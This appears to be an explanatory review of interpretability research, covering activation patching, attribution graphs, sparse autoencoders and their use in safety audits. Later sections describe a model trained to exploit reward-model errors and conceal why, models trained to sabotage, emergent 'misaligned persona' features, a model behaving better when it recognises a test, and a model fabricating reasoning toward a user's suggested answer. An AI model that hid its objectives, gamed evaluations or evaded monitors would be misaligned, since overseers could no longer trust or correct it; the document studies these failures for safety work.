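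Google DeepMind's essay lists the technical reasons. Superposition remains unsolved, especially where a model spreads a feature over several layers. The approximation error of dictionaries "shows no signs of going away". When researchers disable one part of a model, later parts often compensate, which is known as self-repair, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the disabled part did. Models have also become harder to explain because they now reason at length, use tools and work over many turns, while most methods explain the prediction of a single token. Researchers have built small networks that are easier to read, but the team saw no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for frontier models.

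The team thinks a network has some clear structure, which drives the most important parts of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability has made progress on the clear structure but little on the tail. This would explain why researchers can find readable features in almost any model yet leave much of its computation unexplained. It also makes the strongest safety claims harder to support, because a hidden behaviour could be in the tail. Nanda told Wiblin that no field of safety, including interpretability, should be expected to prove that a model isn't deceptive. He would settle for finding deception with medium reliability, as one of several overlapping safeguards.

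Nanda's judgment also depended on timing, because he didn't expect researchers to reach a deep and reliable understanding of models before competition pushed companies to deploy AI at or above human level. Someone who expects such AI to be several decades away could accept all his technical points and still think full understanding worth pursuing.

### The case for carrying on

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he published in a personal capacity a few days after Google DeepMind's essay. He argued that understanding matters most when researchers can't tell from a model's behaviour which explanation is right, as when the model may be scheming. He compared understanding a model to fixing a program with a debugger, which shows the program's inner state, instead of adding lines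 that print a few values and guessing from those.

Gao's other main argument is that if nobody understands why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working on future models. Anthropic's subtraction on Sonnet 4.5 is a good example of a success that might not last, whatever its value today. Gao admits that full understanding "might not even be possible", but thinks the possible gain justifies the bet.

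He also disputed the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's real activations with ones predicted from written explanations and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also check whether a proposed circuit is enough to produce a behaviour when they disable everything else. He wrote that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. That leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, but it also shows how far the field was from its goal in late 2025.

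A commenter answered that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that proving even one claim about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. Gao's supporters could settle for explanations that are merely much more reliable than the alternatives, but the commenter asked why the work should then be called ambitious. Another commenter defended Gao by pointing to a limit of simpler methods. If developers correct a model every time a probe raises an alarm, they may teach it to avoid the probe, as Yudkowsky had warned, whereas if they understood the cause of the problem, they could fix it directly.

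### Finding what nobody was looking for

The best remaining argument for SAEs is that they can produce a list of candidate concepts without labels, while a probe can detect only what somebody has thought to label. Nanda said that SAEs are "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected explanations, but that steering vectors and linear probes beat them when researchers already know which concept they want.

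His team cites a project on hallucination in which researchers found latents that seemed to fire on the names of people and things the model knew facts about. When they steered the model with these latents, it made up answers about unfamiliar names or refused simple questions about familiar ones. The researchers had not been looking for this signal, and a probe for it would have required someone to suspect it existed. The steering results show that the signal affects the model's answers, in addition to appearing as a pattern in the latents' example texts.

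The evidence for this advantage is still weaker than the evidence that probes are better at detection. Most of it consists of individual discoveries, which don't show how often the method fails or what else would have worked. Kantamneni and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons, using SAEs to find faults in datasets. One latent revealed that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were wrongly labelled, and others revealed that AI-written texts in another dataset more often ended with a full stop. The researchers could find the same faults with an ordinary probe by looking at which words in a large body of text it responded to most strongly. The SAE was quicker and more convenient, and they thought it might still do better on less obvious faults.

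### Do proxy tasks crowd out understanding?

Critics also objected to how Google DeepMind chose its research. One commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and thought that demanding a plan for impact drives scientists away from important discoveries. Google DeepMind's researchers partly agreed in their essay. They disagreed among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs, and wanted some of it to continue. But they argued that interpretability already attracts more undirected research than it should, because researchers enjoy it.

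*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post, makes a more specific complaint. Interpretability research can succeed by improving understanding or by improving a chosen measure, such as how often a monitor catches deception. The blogger expects that teams pursuing both will end up pursuing only the measure, because progress on it is easier to show. Work with a model's internals is also slower and more expensive than prompting, but has to outperform prompting to continue. A project that reveals something true about a model but doesn't improve the measure gets dropped.

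The blogger's example is a recent method that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its developers say that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the descriptions could include things that aren't there. Such a tool might score well on a benchmark and still mislead the people who rely on it.

Google DeepMind's partial answer was that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for example by having researchers predict which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, or try to find a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. This answers the simplest form of the complaint, but someone still has to decide which predictions are worth testing, and small facts about how a network works may never seem important enough. The blogger gave no evidence about how many projects have been dropped in this way. The risk seems real for a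 team that judges ideas after two weeks, as Google DeepMind tries to, but smaller for a field in which other groups work differently.

### Where other laboratories stood

Not all other groups followed Google DeepMind. At OpenAI, Gao and his colleagues were training small models with few internal connections to explain some of the models' behaviour completely. Anthropic was tracing circuits in its frontier models, an approach that Gao described as giving up some rigour for scale.

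Anthropic also had a team of five under Jack Lindsey. Google DeepMind held up the team's work, including the experiment on Sonnet 4.5, as a model of pragmatic interpretability, though the team worked differently from Google DeepMind. It started with an interesting question, explored freely with features, probes and steering, and used measurable tasks mainly to confirm a finding at the end. Google DeepMind thought this suited people with early access to new frontier models, where there is a lot to find.

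Goodfire was the most openly optimistic. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box and predicts that researchers can build the necessary tools before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. *Intentional Design* also proposes using interpretability to steer how models develop during training. As an interpretability company, Goodfire has an obvious interest in this being possible. Cammarata's essay on legible neurons came out of the same company in October 2026.

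Work on SAEs also continued after Google DeepMind questioned the field's investment in the method. The Qwen-Scope dictionaries and those of He and colleagues appeared in 2026.

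## Circuits, from hand tracing to attribution graphs

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers have to find out which parts of the model influence which others. They could not learn this even from a complete list of labelled features. In 2020 Olah and colleagues traced these influences for curve detectors by reading the weights between neurons. In language models, where attention also moves information between tokens, researchers have relied more on experiments in which they change part of a running model and see what happens.

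### Swapping activations between two sentences

The standard experiment is activation patching. A researcher runs a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies one component's output from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. A large change means the component carries information about the difference.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of experiment to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, continues prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measured the model's preference by its logits, the scores it gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. The correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to about 35 times the probability.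 The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of sentences.

To test one attention head, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the difference between the two names' logits.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", and save the head's output. This sentence has no single right answer.
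3. Run the original sentence again, replacing the head's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

A head can affect the output directly or through later heads, and a simple patch mixes the two effects. Suppose component A feeds B and C, and C also feeds B, with C = 3A and B = 2A + C. Lowering A from 1 to 0 lowers B from 5 to 0. If the researcher changes only what B receives directly from A, B falls from 5 to 3, so A contributes 2 directly and 3 through C. Wang and colleagues isolated direct effects in this way and called the method path patching. They worked backwards from the output, finding the heads that directly affected it, then the heads that affected those, and so on.

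To determine what to copy, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more the head attends to that key's token, meaning it copies more of the token's value.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Wang and colleagues found 26 that together do most of the task, and sorted them into seven kinds:

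| Kind of head | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has already occurred |
| Induction heads | Send much the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the sentence, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
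| Name mover heads | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The heads therefore find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues tested several of these roles separately. They simulated each of the three name movers attending to a single name and found that the name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the four S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to "John".

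### How well the circuit held up

If the 26 heads do the task, they should be able to do it without the others. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names, which removes information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The remaining circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. They use the term "faithfulness" for how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance.

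They found the backup heads by accident. When they disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. This was an early example of the self-repair that makes patching less reliable.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. If the model has a spare mechanism that the circuit lacks, the model will do better. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one kind at a time. But a search for the worst sets to remove found a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference. A much smaller circuit,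 without the backup and negative heads, did about as badly in this search. The faithfulness score had therefore not shown how incomplete the explanation was.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. Since the model relies on detecting which name occurs twice, a second "Mary" should lead it to the wrong name. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the passages, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a third "John" instead did not have this effect. This is the kind of successful prediction hoped for in *Zoom In*, though Wang and colleagues admitted that somebody could have found such sentences without the circuit.

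The circuit also covers less of the model's behaviour than the 99.3% figure may suggest. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets only about 80% of such prompts right. The figures probably differ because Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, while other words can outrank both. They also left every MLP layer running in their experiments. Disabling all of these layers after the first made the model unable to do the task, and they did not work out why.

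### A model 600 times larger

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but not how it works out which answer is right. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family could not do this. It scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answer instead. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% on letters.

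Once a scaling factor is fixed, a model's final logits are the sum of its components' contributions, so Lieberum and colleagues could measure every direct contribution without re-running the model for each one. Forty-five components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

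The most interesting of the 45 were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. The letter alone isn't enough to identify the right answer, because the answer's text comes after it and a transformer passes information only forwards. Other heads appear to collect information from the text of the right answer and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it to form their queries.

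Lieberum and colleagues then asked what information the queries and keys contain. They could compress both to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". This explanation held when they changed the punctuation. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads apparently use both general information about list position and something specific to the usual letters. Lieberum and colleagues summarized the heads in a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that the names in it were correct only to a first approximation and could mislead on odd inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

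Patching therefore worked on a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small, which supports Olah's view that circuit research could scale. Interpreting what it found was harder. The researchers had also chosen an easy part of the task and did not study how Chinchilla determines the correct answer. Two of the heads with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not satisfactorily explain.

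Heads and whole MLP layers are also crude units, because each does many unrelated jobs on other text. Once researchers had dictionaries of latents, they could try to build circuits from the latents instead.

### Replacing the neurons with a transcoder

An SAE breaks the activations at one place in a model into latents. SAEs can show that a latent for Texas is active before an MLP layer and a latent for Austin after it, but not how the layer computed one from the other. A transcoder is trained to predict the layer's output from its input, using a small number of active latents.

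Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer version at Anthropic. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l and yₗ is the output of the MLP layer there, the latents' activations and the prediction of yₗ are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

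where Eₗ is the encoder at layer l and D₁ₗ holds the vectors that the latents of layer 1 add at layer l. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷₗ and yₗ, added up over all layers, plus a penalty for active latents. The penalty levels off as a latent gets stronger, so it mostly discourages extra latents and does little to weaken strong ones.

The cross-layer design shortens the chains that researchers have to follow. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents that did little except strengthen one another. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents in the first layer. On a similar prompt, it shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that the merged version may work differently from the model. If Copenhagen and Denmark features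 reinforce each other across layers in the model, a merged latent hides this.

They then ran the model with the transcoder's predictions in place of all its MLP outputs. They tested this on an 18-layer research model, using text whose next token the model predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest dictionary, of 10 million latents, the substitute and the original agreed on the most likely next token about half the time. Errors compound because those in early layers disturb the inputs of later ones. The 30-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, rebuilt the MLP outputs with an average error of about 22%, compared with 11.5% for the research model, even though it used far more active latents on each token. Agreement on Haiku may therefore be lower.

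### Building a graph for one prompt

A substitute that disagrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for explaining what the model did, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it for each prompt. They measure the transcoder's error at every layer and token in a run of the original model, and add these errors back as fixed terms. They also keep that run's attention patterns (how much each head attended to each token) and the factors by which the model rescaled its residual stream. The adjusted substitute produces exactly the original activations and output for that prompt. The construction guarantees this agreement, so it is not evidence that the substitute works the same way as the model.

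Freezing the attention also makes the calculation simple. With the pattern fixed, a head only copies set proportions of information between tokens, which is a linear operation. The influence of one latent on another is then

influence = activation of the earlier latent × weight between the two

The weight from one latent to a later one adds up all the linear routes between them, through the residual stream and through attention heads. The later latent's input is the sum of the influences on it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a latent for saying "Austin" receives input from a Texas latent with activation 4 and weight 0.5, a latent for saying a capital with activation 3 and weight 0.4, and an error term of 0.3. Its input is (4 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.4) + 0.3 = 3.5, and if its threshold is 1, it activates at 3.5. The Texas latent supplies 57% of the input. The error term has no inputs of its own,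 so nobody can trace it back further.

The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs, and whose links are the influences between them. About 100 latents are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program prunes the graph. It scales the influences entering each node to add up to 1, then scores each node by the total strength of its paths to the output, where a path's strength is the product of its links. The program keeps the highest-scoring nodes and links.

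Pruning makes a graph smaller but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues measured the loss with a completeness score, the share of the influence on important nodes that does not come from errors or pruned nodes. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58.

People then label the remaining latents based on the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and their neighbours in the graph. They also group latents that play the same role. For example, three latents for the word "digital" in different contexts can count as one if all that matters is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this, but no method they tested was good enough, so the grouping depends on a researcher's judgment.

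The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, because the substitute might use different mechanisms. To test it, the researchers change a group of latents in the original model and check whether the other groups and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

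The graph contained both routes. On the longer one, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activated others that prepare the model to name a capital city. The Texas and capital-city latents together activated latents for saying "Austin". The shorter route linked Dallas directly to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues settled on their labels and groups before running the tests. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened and the model named other state capitals, while the latents for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the latents for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

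In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and found a group of latents for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain unless an intermediate step for the state affects the answer. The researchers made similar swaps with places that are not US states, though some needed stronger activations, which may mean that such places fit less naturally into the circuit.

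### Rhymes and sums

Lindsey and colleagues also asked whether the model plans ahead when it writes verse, although it produces only one token at a time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyming word when it reached the end of the second line.

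These latents also affected the words in between. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a line that worked towards "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. The experiments are good evidence that the model can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed the planned words, or the model may not have planned any.

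Arithmetic is a better subject for checking labels, because people can run every two-digit sum and see exactly when a latent fires. For 36 + 59, the model used several routes in parallel. One estimated the answer at around 92. Another used something like a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together, these gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the rough size of the original sum. Suppressing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92.

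When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as schools teach, but the graph contained no such procedure. The model learned to add and to describe addition in separate ways, and nothing in its training forced the two to agree.

The latent for 6 and 9 also fired in text that doesn't look like a sum. In an academic reference, it fired on volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, so the publication year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a latent for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A label based only on prompts that ask for sums would have missed this use.

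In another case, a user suggested an answer for the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. The model's written steps led to that answer, but the graph indicated that it had worked backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate value that would fit. This bears on Segerie's 2023 argument that developers can rely on reading a model's reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues point out that they had a good idea of what they would find before they looked.

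### The share of prompts that gave insight

Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method worked on them. They estimated that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The figure is their own judgment of a method they built, and they didn't select the prompts at random.

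The work is also slow. A trained person can often spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and get an overall picture in one or two hours, but testing it takes more time. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph covers one output token, so at an hour per graph, a researcher would need about 1,000 hours for a 1,000-token answer. Many of those tokens would be uninteresting, but someone would have to identify them.

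Ameisen and colleagues measured how faithful the substitute is to the original by making the same small change in both and comparing the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each layer, and larger dictionaries did not help. The graphs were still a useful guide. The estimated influence of one latent on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first latent off in the original model.

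The interventions in the case studies were weaker tests than they may appear. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents at once, checked only the direction of the effect, and tried several layers before reporting the one with the largest effect. For some interventions, the experiment's design guarantees that the effect on later latents will match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

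Attribution graphs miss several kinds of computation. Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling, for malicious software, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also leave out inactive latents, although a latent may matter because another one suppressed it. Ameisen and colleagues could find such latents only by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin.

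Splitting is a problem too. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that fired on all of them, but found none. The latents also became more specific as the dictionary grew. This makes it hard to say whether two prompts use the same mechanism, since different latents might have the same function. Labels can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. The team had mislabelled latents even for sums when it relied on example texts alone, and it expected to do worse on subtler subjects such as the many kinds of refusal.

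### What frozen attention hides

Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, a graph can trace information from one token to another but can't explain why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show how an attention head found the right word to copy by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before. Earlier researchers had worked this out in much smaller models, and the team acknowledged that its method was a step backwards in this respect.

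Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers B. According to the graph, this is because of latents that mark the text after "(B)", but the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. With further work by hand, the team found three latents that seem to mark the correct answer, but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues had explained more of how a model chooses the letter, using whole attention heads, though they too left out how a model identifies the correct answer.

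Freezing attention can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In one experiment, Haiku began to answer a harmful request, then refused at the start of a new sentence. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the latents for new sentences and kept attention frozen, the model refused more directly. When they let attention respond to the suppression, the model kept complying.

Ameisen and colleagues proposed a way to fill this gap. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on the match between a query and a key, so researchers can divide it among pairs of latents, one on each token. In the Aunt Sally example, one such pair might be a latent for "Aunt" on the current token and a latent on "Sally" for a name that follows "Aunt". But 100 active latents on each token give 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens. Several heads may also share one job, in which case no single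 head's pairs fully explain it. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method of this kind that added explanations of attention to its graphs. It addresses the largest gap the team had identified, but it complicates graphs that were already slow to read.

### Tools and other units

In May 2025 Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced *circuit-tracer*, a free software library that computes and displays attribution graphs of open models and lets users change latents to test the graphs. People can also explore the graphs on a website. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project with the research group Decode Research. Researchers outside Anthropic could then check the method on any open model for which somebody had already trained a transcoder, but they can't repeat the published examples on Haiku because its weights are private.

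Outside researchers asked whether the transcoder is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues had tried building graphs from the model's own neurons, ignoring weak activations, and found that transcoder latents did better on every measure they used. But they said neurons could still give useful results, which fits Arora and colleagues' later finding that neuron circuits can be just as sparse. If this holds more widely, neurons have a clear advantage because researchers don't have to train a substitute or wonder whether it works like the original, though the difficulties with attention would remain.

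### Models trained to be easier to trace

Leo Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the models themselves easier to interpret. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, published in November 2025, they trained small language models in which most of the weights had to be zero. Each neuron in these models connects to only a few others, so it is less able to combine unrelated functions, and a person has fewer connections to read.

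They gave these models simple tasks, mostly in the programming language Python, and removed parts until only those needed for the task remained. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit used one neuron to detect quotation marks and another to tell single marks from double ones. An attention head then copied the type of mark to the end of the text. The researchers tested such circuits by fixing everything else in the model at its average value. This test is stricter than the one behind the 87% score for the Mary and John circuit because it also covers the MLP layers.

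The sparse models' circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than circuits that performed the same task equally well in ordinary models of similar general ability. But sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one to help explain the ordinary one, but described the results as preliminary. Their work shows that a language model's circuits can be much clearer than those in GPT-2 small, but not whether anyone can get the same clarity in a model that people would want to use.

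### AI agents as circuit tracers

If reading a graph takes hours, AI systems could do it instead. Lindsey and colleagues expected AI to help suggest and test hypotheses, and by late 2026 Goodfire was using AI agents to run experiments on single neurons. But people then need to check the agents' explanations, and the natural test is whether an agent can rediscover a circuit that researchers have already worked out.

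*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a flawed answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 about the circuit for the Mary and John task. GPT-5 described name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads, but it referred to heads reported in published work and tutorials, so at least part of the answer came from memory. It credited the original study to Anthropic, although the researchers mostly worked at Redwood Research. It also wrote that the S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's logit, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that they act on the name movers' attention.

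An agent can therefore score well by repeating what it has read, including on the best-studied circuit in the field. Testing it on unpublished circuits avoids this but leaves no agreed answer to compare with. Instead, the agent has to predict the effect of an untried change to the model, and somebody has to make the change and check the prediction.

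## Interpretability tools in safety audits of frontier models

In 2023 Anthropic hoped that auditors would one day review a model as programmers review code and find anything unsafe. Since 2025 the company has tried its interpretability tools in audits, first on a model with a planted fault and then on models it was about to release. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the developer of both the models and the tools.

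### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test with a known answer, the kind Casper had favoured in 2023. One group of researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective. Four other teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model without knowing how it was trained.

The objective concerned the reward model, a second AI that imitates human judgment and scores a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it then exploited the other five as well. The only thing the 52 behaviours have in common is the belief that they earn high scores, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the model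 did all of them for that reason. They also trained it never to admit the reason.

Three of the four teams found the answer. Each discovered the small part of the training data that described the errors, and could then read the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

The best team found the data after one researcher spent 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the latents until finding one for errors in reward models. Anthropic later found the crucial documents just as well by using the same sentence as a query for semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. This weakened the initial impression that the autoencoder had extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

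The SAE did better when the auditor started from an odd behaviour. Searching the data with a chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes. But the latents active while the model wrote that recipe included some for reward-model errors, and the researchers switched these on and off to show that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. A text search can't provide this kind of causal evidence, though the evidence is still far from a trace of the computation. The researchers also interpreted the latents by reading the training texts that activated them, so this method depended on the training data too.

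Some methods that took less effort also worked. When auditors started the model's answer with text that looked like a private notepad, the model sometimes revealed that it was taking care not to mention reward models. It was also worse at keeping the secret when it had to write the user's side of the conversation.

Anthropic concluded that its work so far "doesn't tell us if interpretability provides value for alignment audits in practice". The test was one game with four teams, and a real fault may not come with documents that explain it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that people can't replay a game once they know the answer, and that auditors vary in skill. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy of the model and its data with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others could try their tools on it.

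An auditing game also tests only the kind of fault its designers planted. For a later game, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. It did not train them to hide the sabotage or evade the audit, though concealment is what makes a deceptive model hard to catch.

### "Persona" latents

OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, a fault that arises without anybody planting it. A model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that such training activates latents for "misaligned personas", and that one for a "toxic persona" matters most. Raising this latent's activation made models misbehave, and lowering it made misaligned models behave better.

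The latent also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones. Sometimes it revealed that a training procedure was producing a misaligned model before the researchers could see any misbehaviour in sampled answers. This is the clearest case of a latent giving useful information earlier than the ordinary test.

Other researchers have since found similar latents in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after training that made them misaligned. The training strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single latents produced misalignment in up to 62% of an aligned model's answers, and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misalignment. When the researchers searched a million web documents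 for the source of the latents, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

A latent found by comparing a good model with a bad one may only describe the difference between them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before training any misaligned model and comparing them with random directions. It also cites earlier work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction in activation space. This evidence makes it more likely that the persona already exists in the model before bad training, and that bad training strengthens it.

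The persona work therefore explains more than most audits. It identifies something inside the model that can cause the behaviour and suggests where the model learned it, although nobody has traced how the persona changes each answer. The SAE may not have been essential, because the difference in mean activations between the original and misaligned models would also give a direction, though labelling it takes more work. OpenAI could also reverse the misbehaviour without the latents, by training the model further on a small amount of harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment.

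### Signs that a model recognises a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in 2025, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a partly trained version of the model. They then used prompts from several safety tests to measure which latents were more active in the final version than in an early one.

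One test used staged scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence. In these scenarios, a latent for "fake or suspicious content" showed the largest increase in activation. Related latents, for fictional content and for machine-generated text, also ranked among the top ten in some of the tests. The same lists included latents for word fragments, JavaScript code and colons in data files, so people still had to decide which changes mattered.

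The researchers suppressed 14 directions in the model's activations, one at a time, to find out how much its good behaviour depended on recognising the tests. Ten were SAE latents, and four were differences between the model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

| Test | How often the model mentioned being tested | Misbehaviour normally | Highest misbehaviour under suppression |
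|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0 | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the staged temptations, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but misbehaviour rose to no more than 5% for most directions and did not rise at all for some. Suppressing ten random latents had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned tests and caused no misbehaviour. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved about 11% of the time on the staged temptations and over 40% on research sabotage. So recognising tests accounted for part of the new model's better scores, but the model had probably also improved.

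Reading the answers would have revealed much of this, since the model usually announced that it was being tested. Another method used only the model's outputs. Logit diff amplification exaggerates whatever has changed between two models by choosing each token from

amplified logits = new + α × (new − old)

If the new model gives a token a logit of 3 and the old one gives it 1, setting α to 1 adds the difference of 2 to the new model's logit, raising it to 5. With the difference amplified this way, Sonnet 4.5 said more often and earlier that it was being tested. The prompt differences, which don't require a sparse autoencoder, did about as well as the latents.

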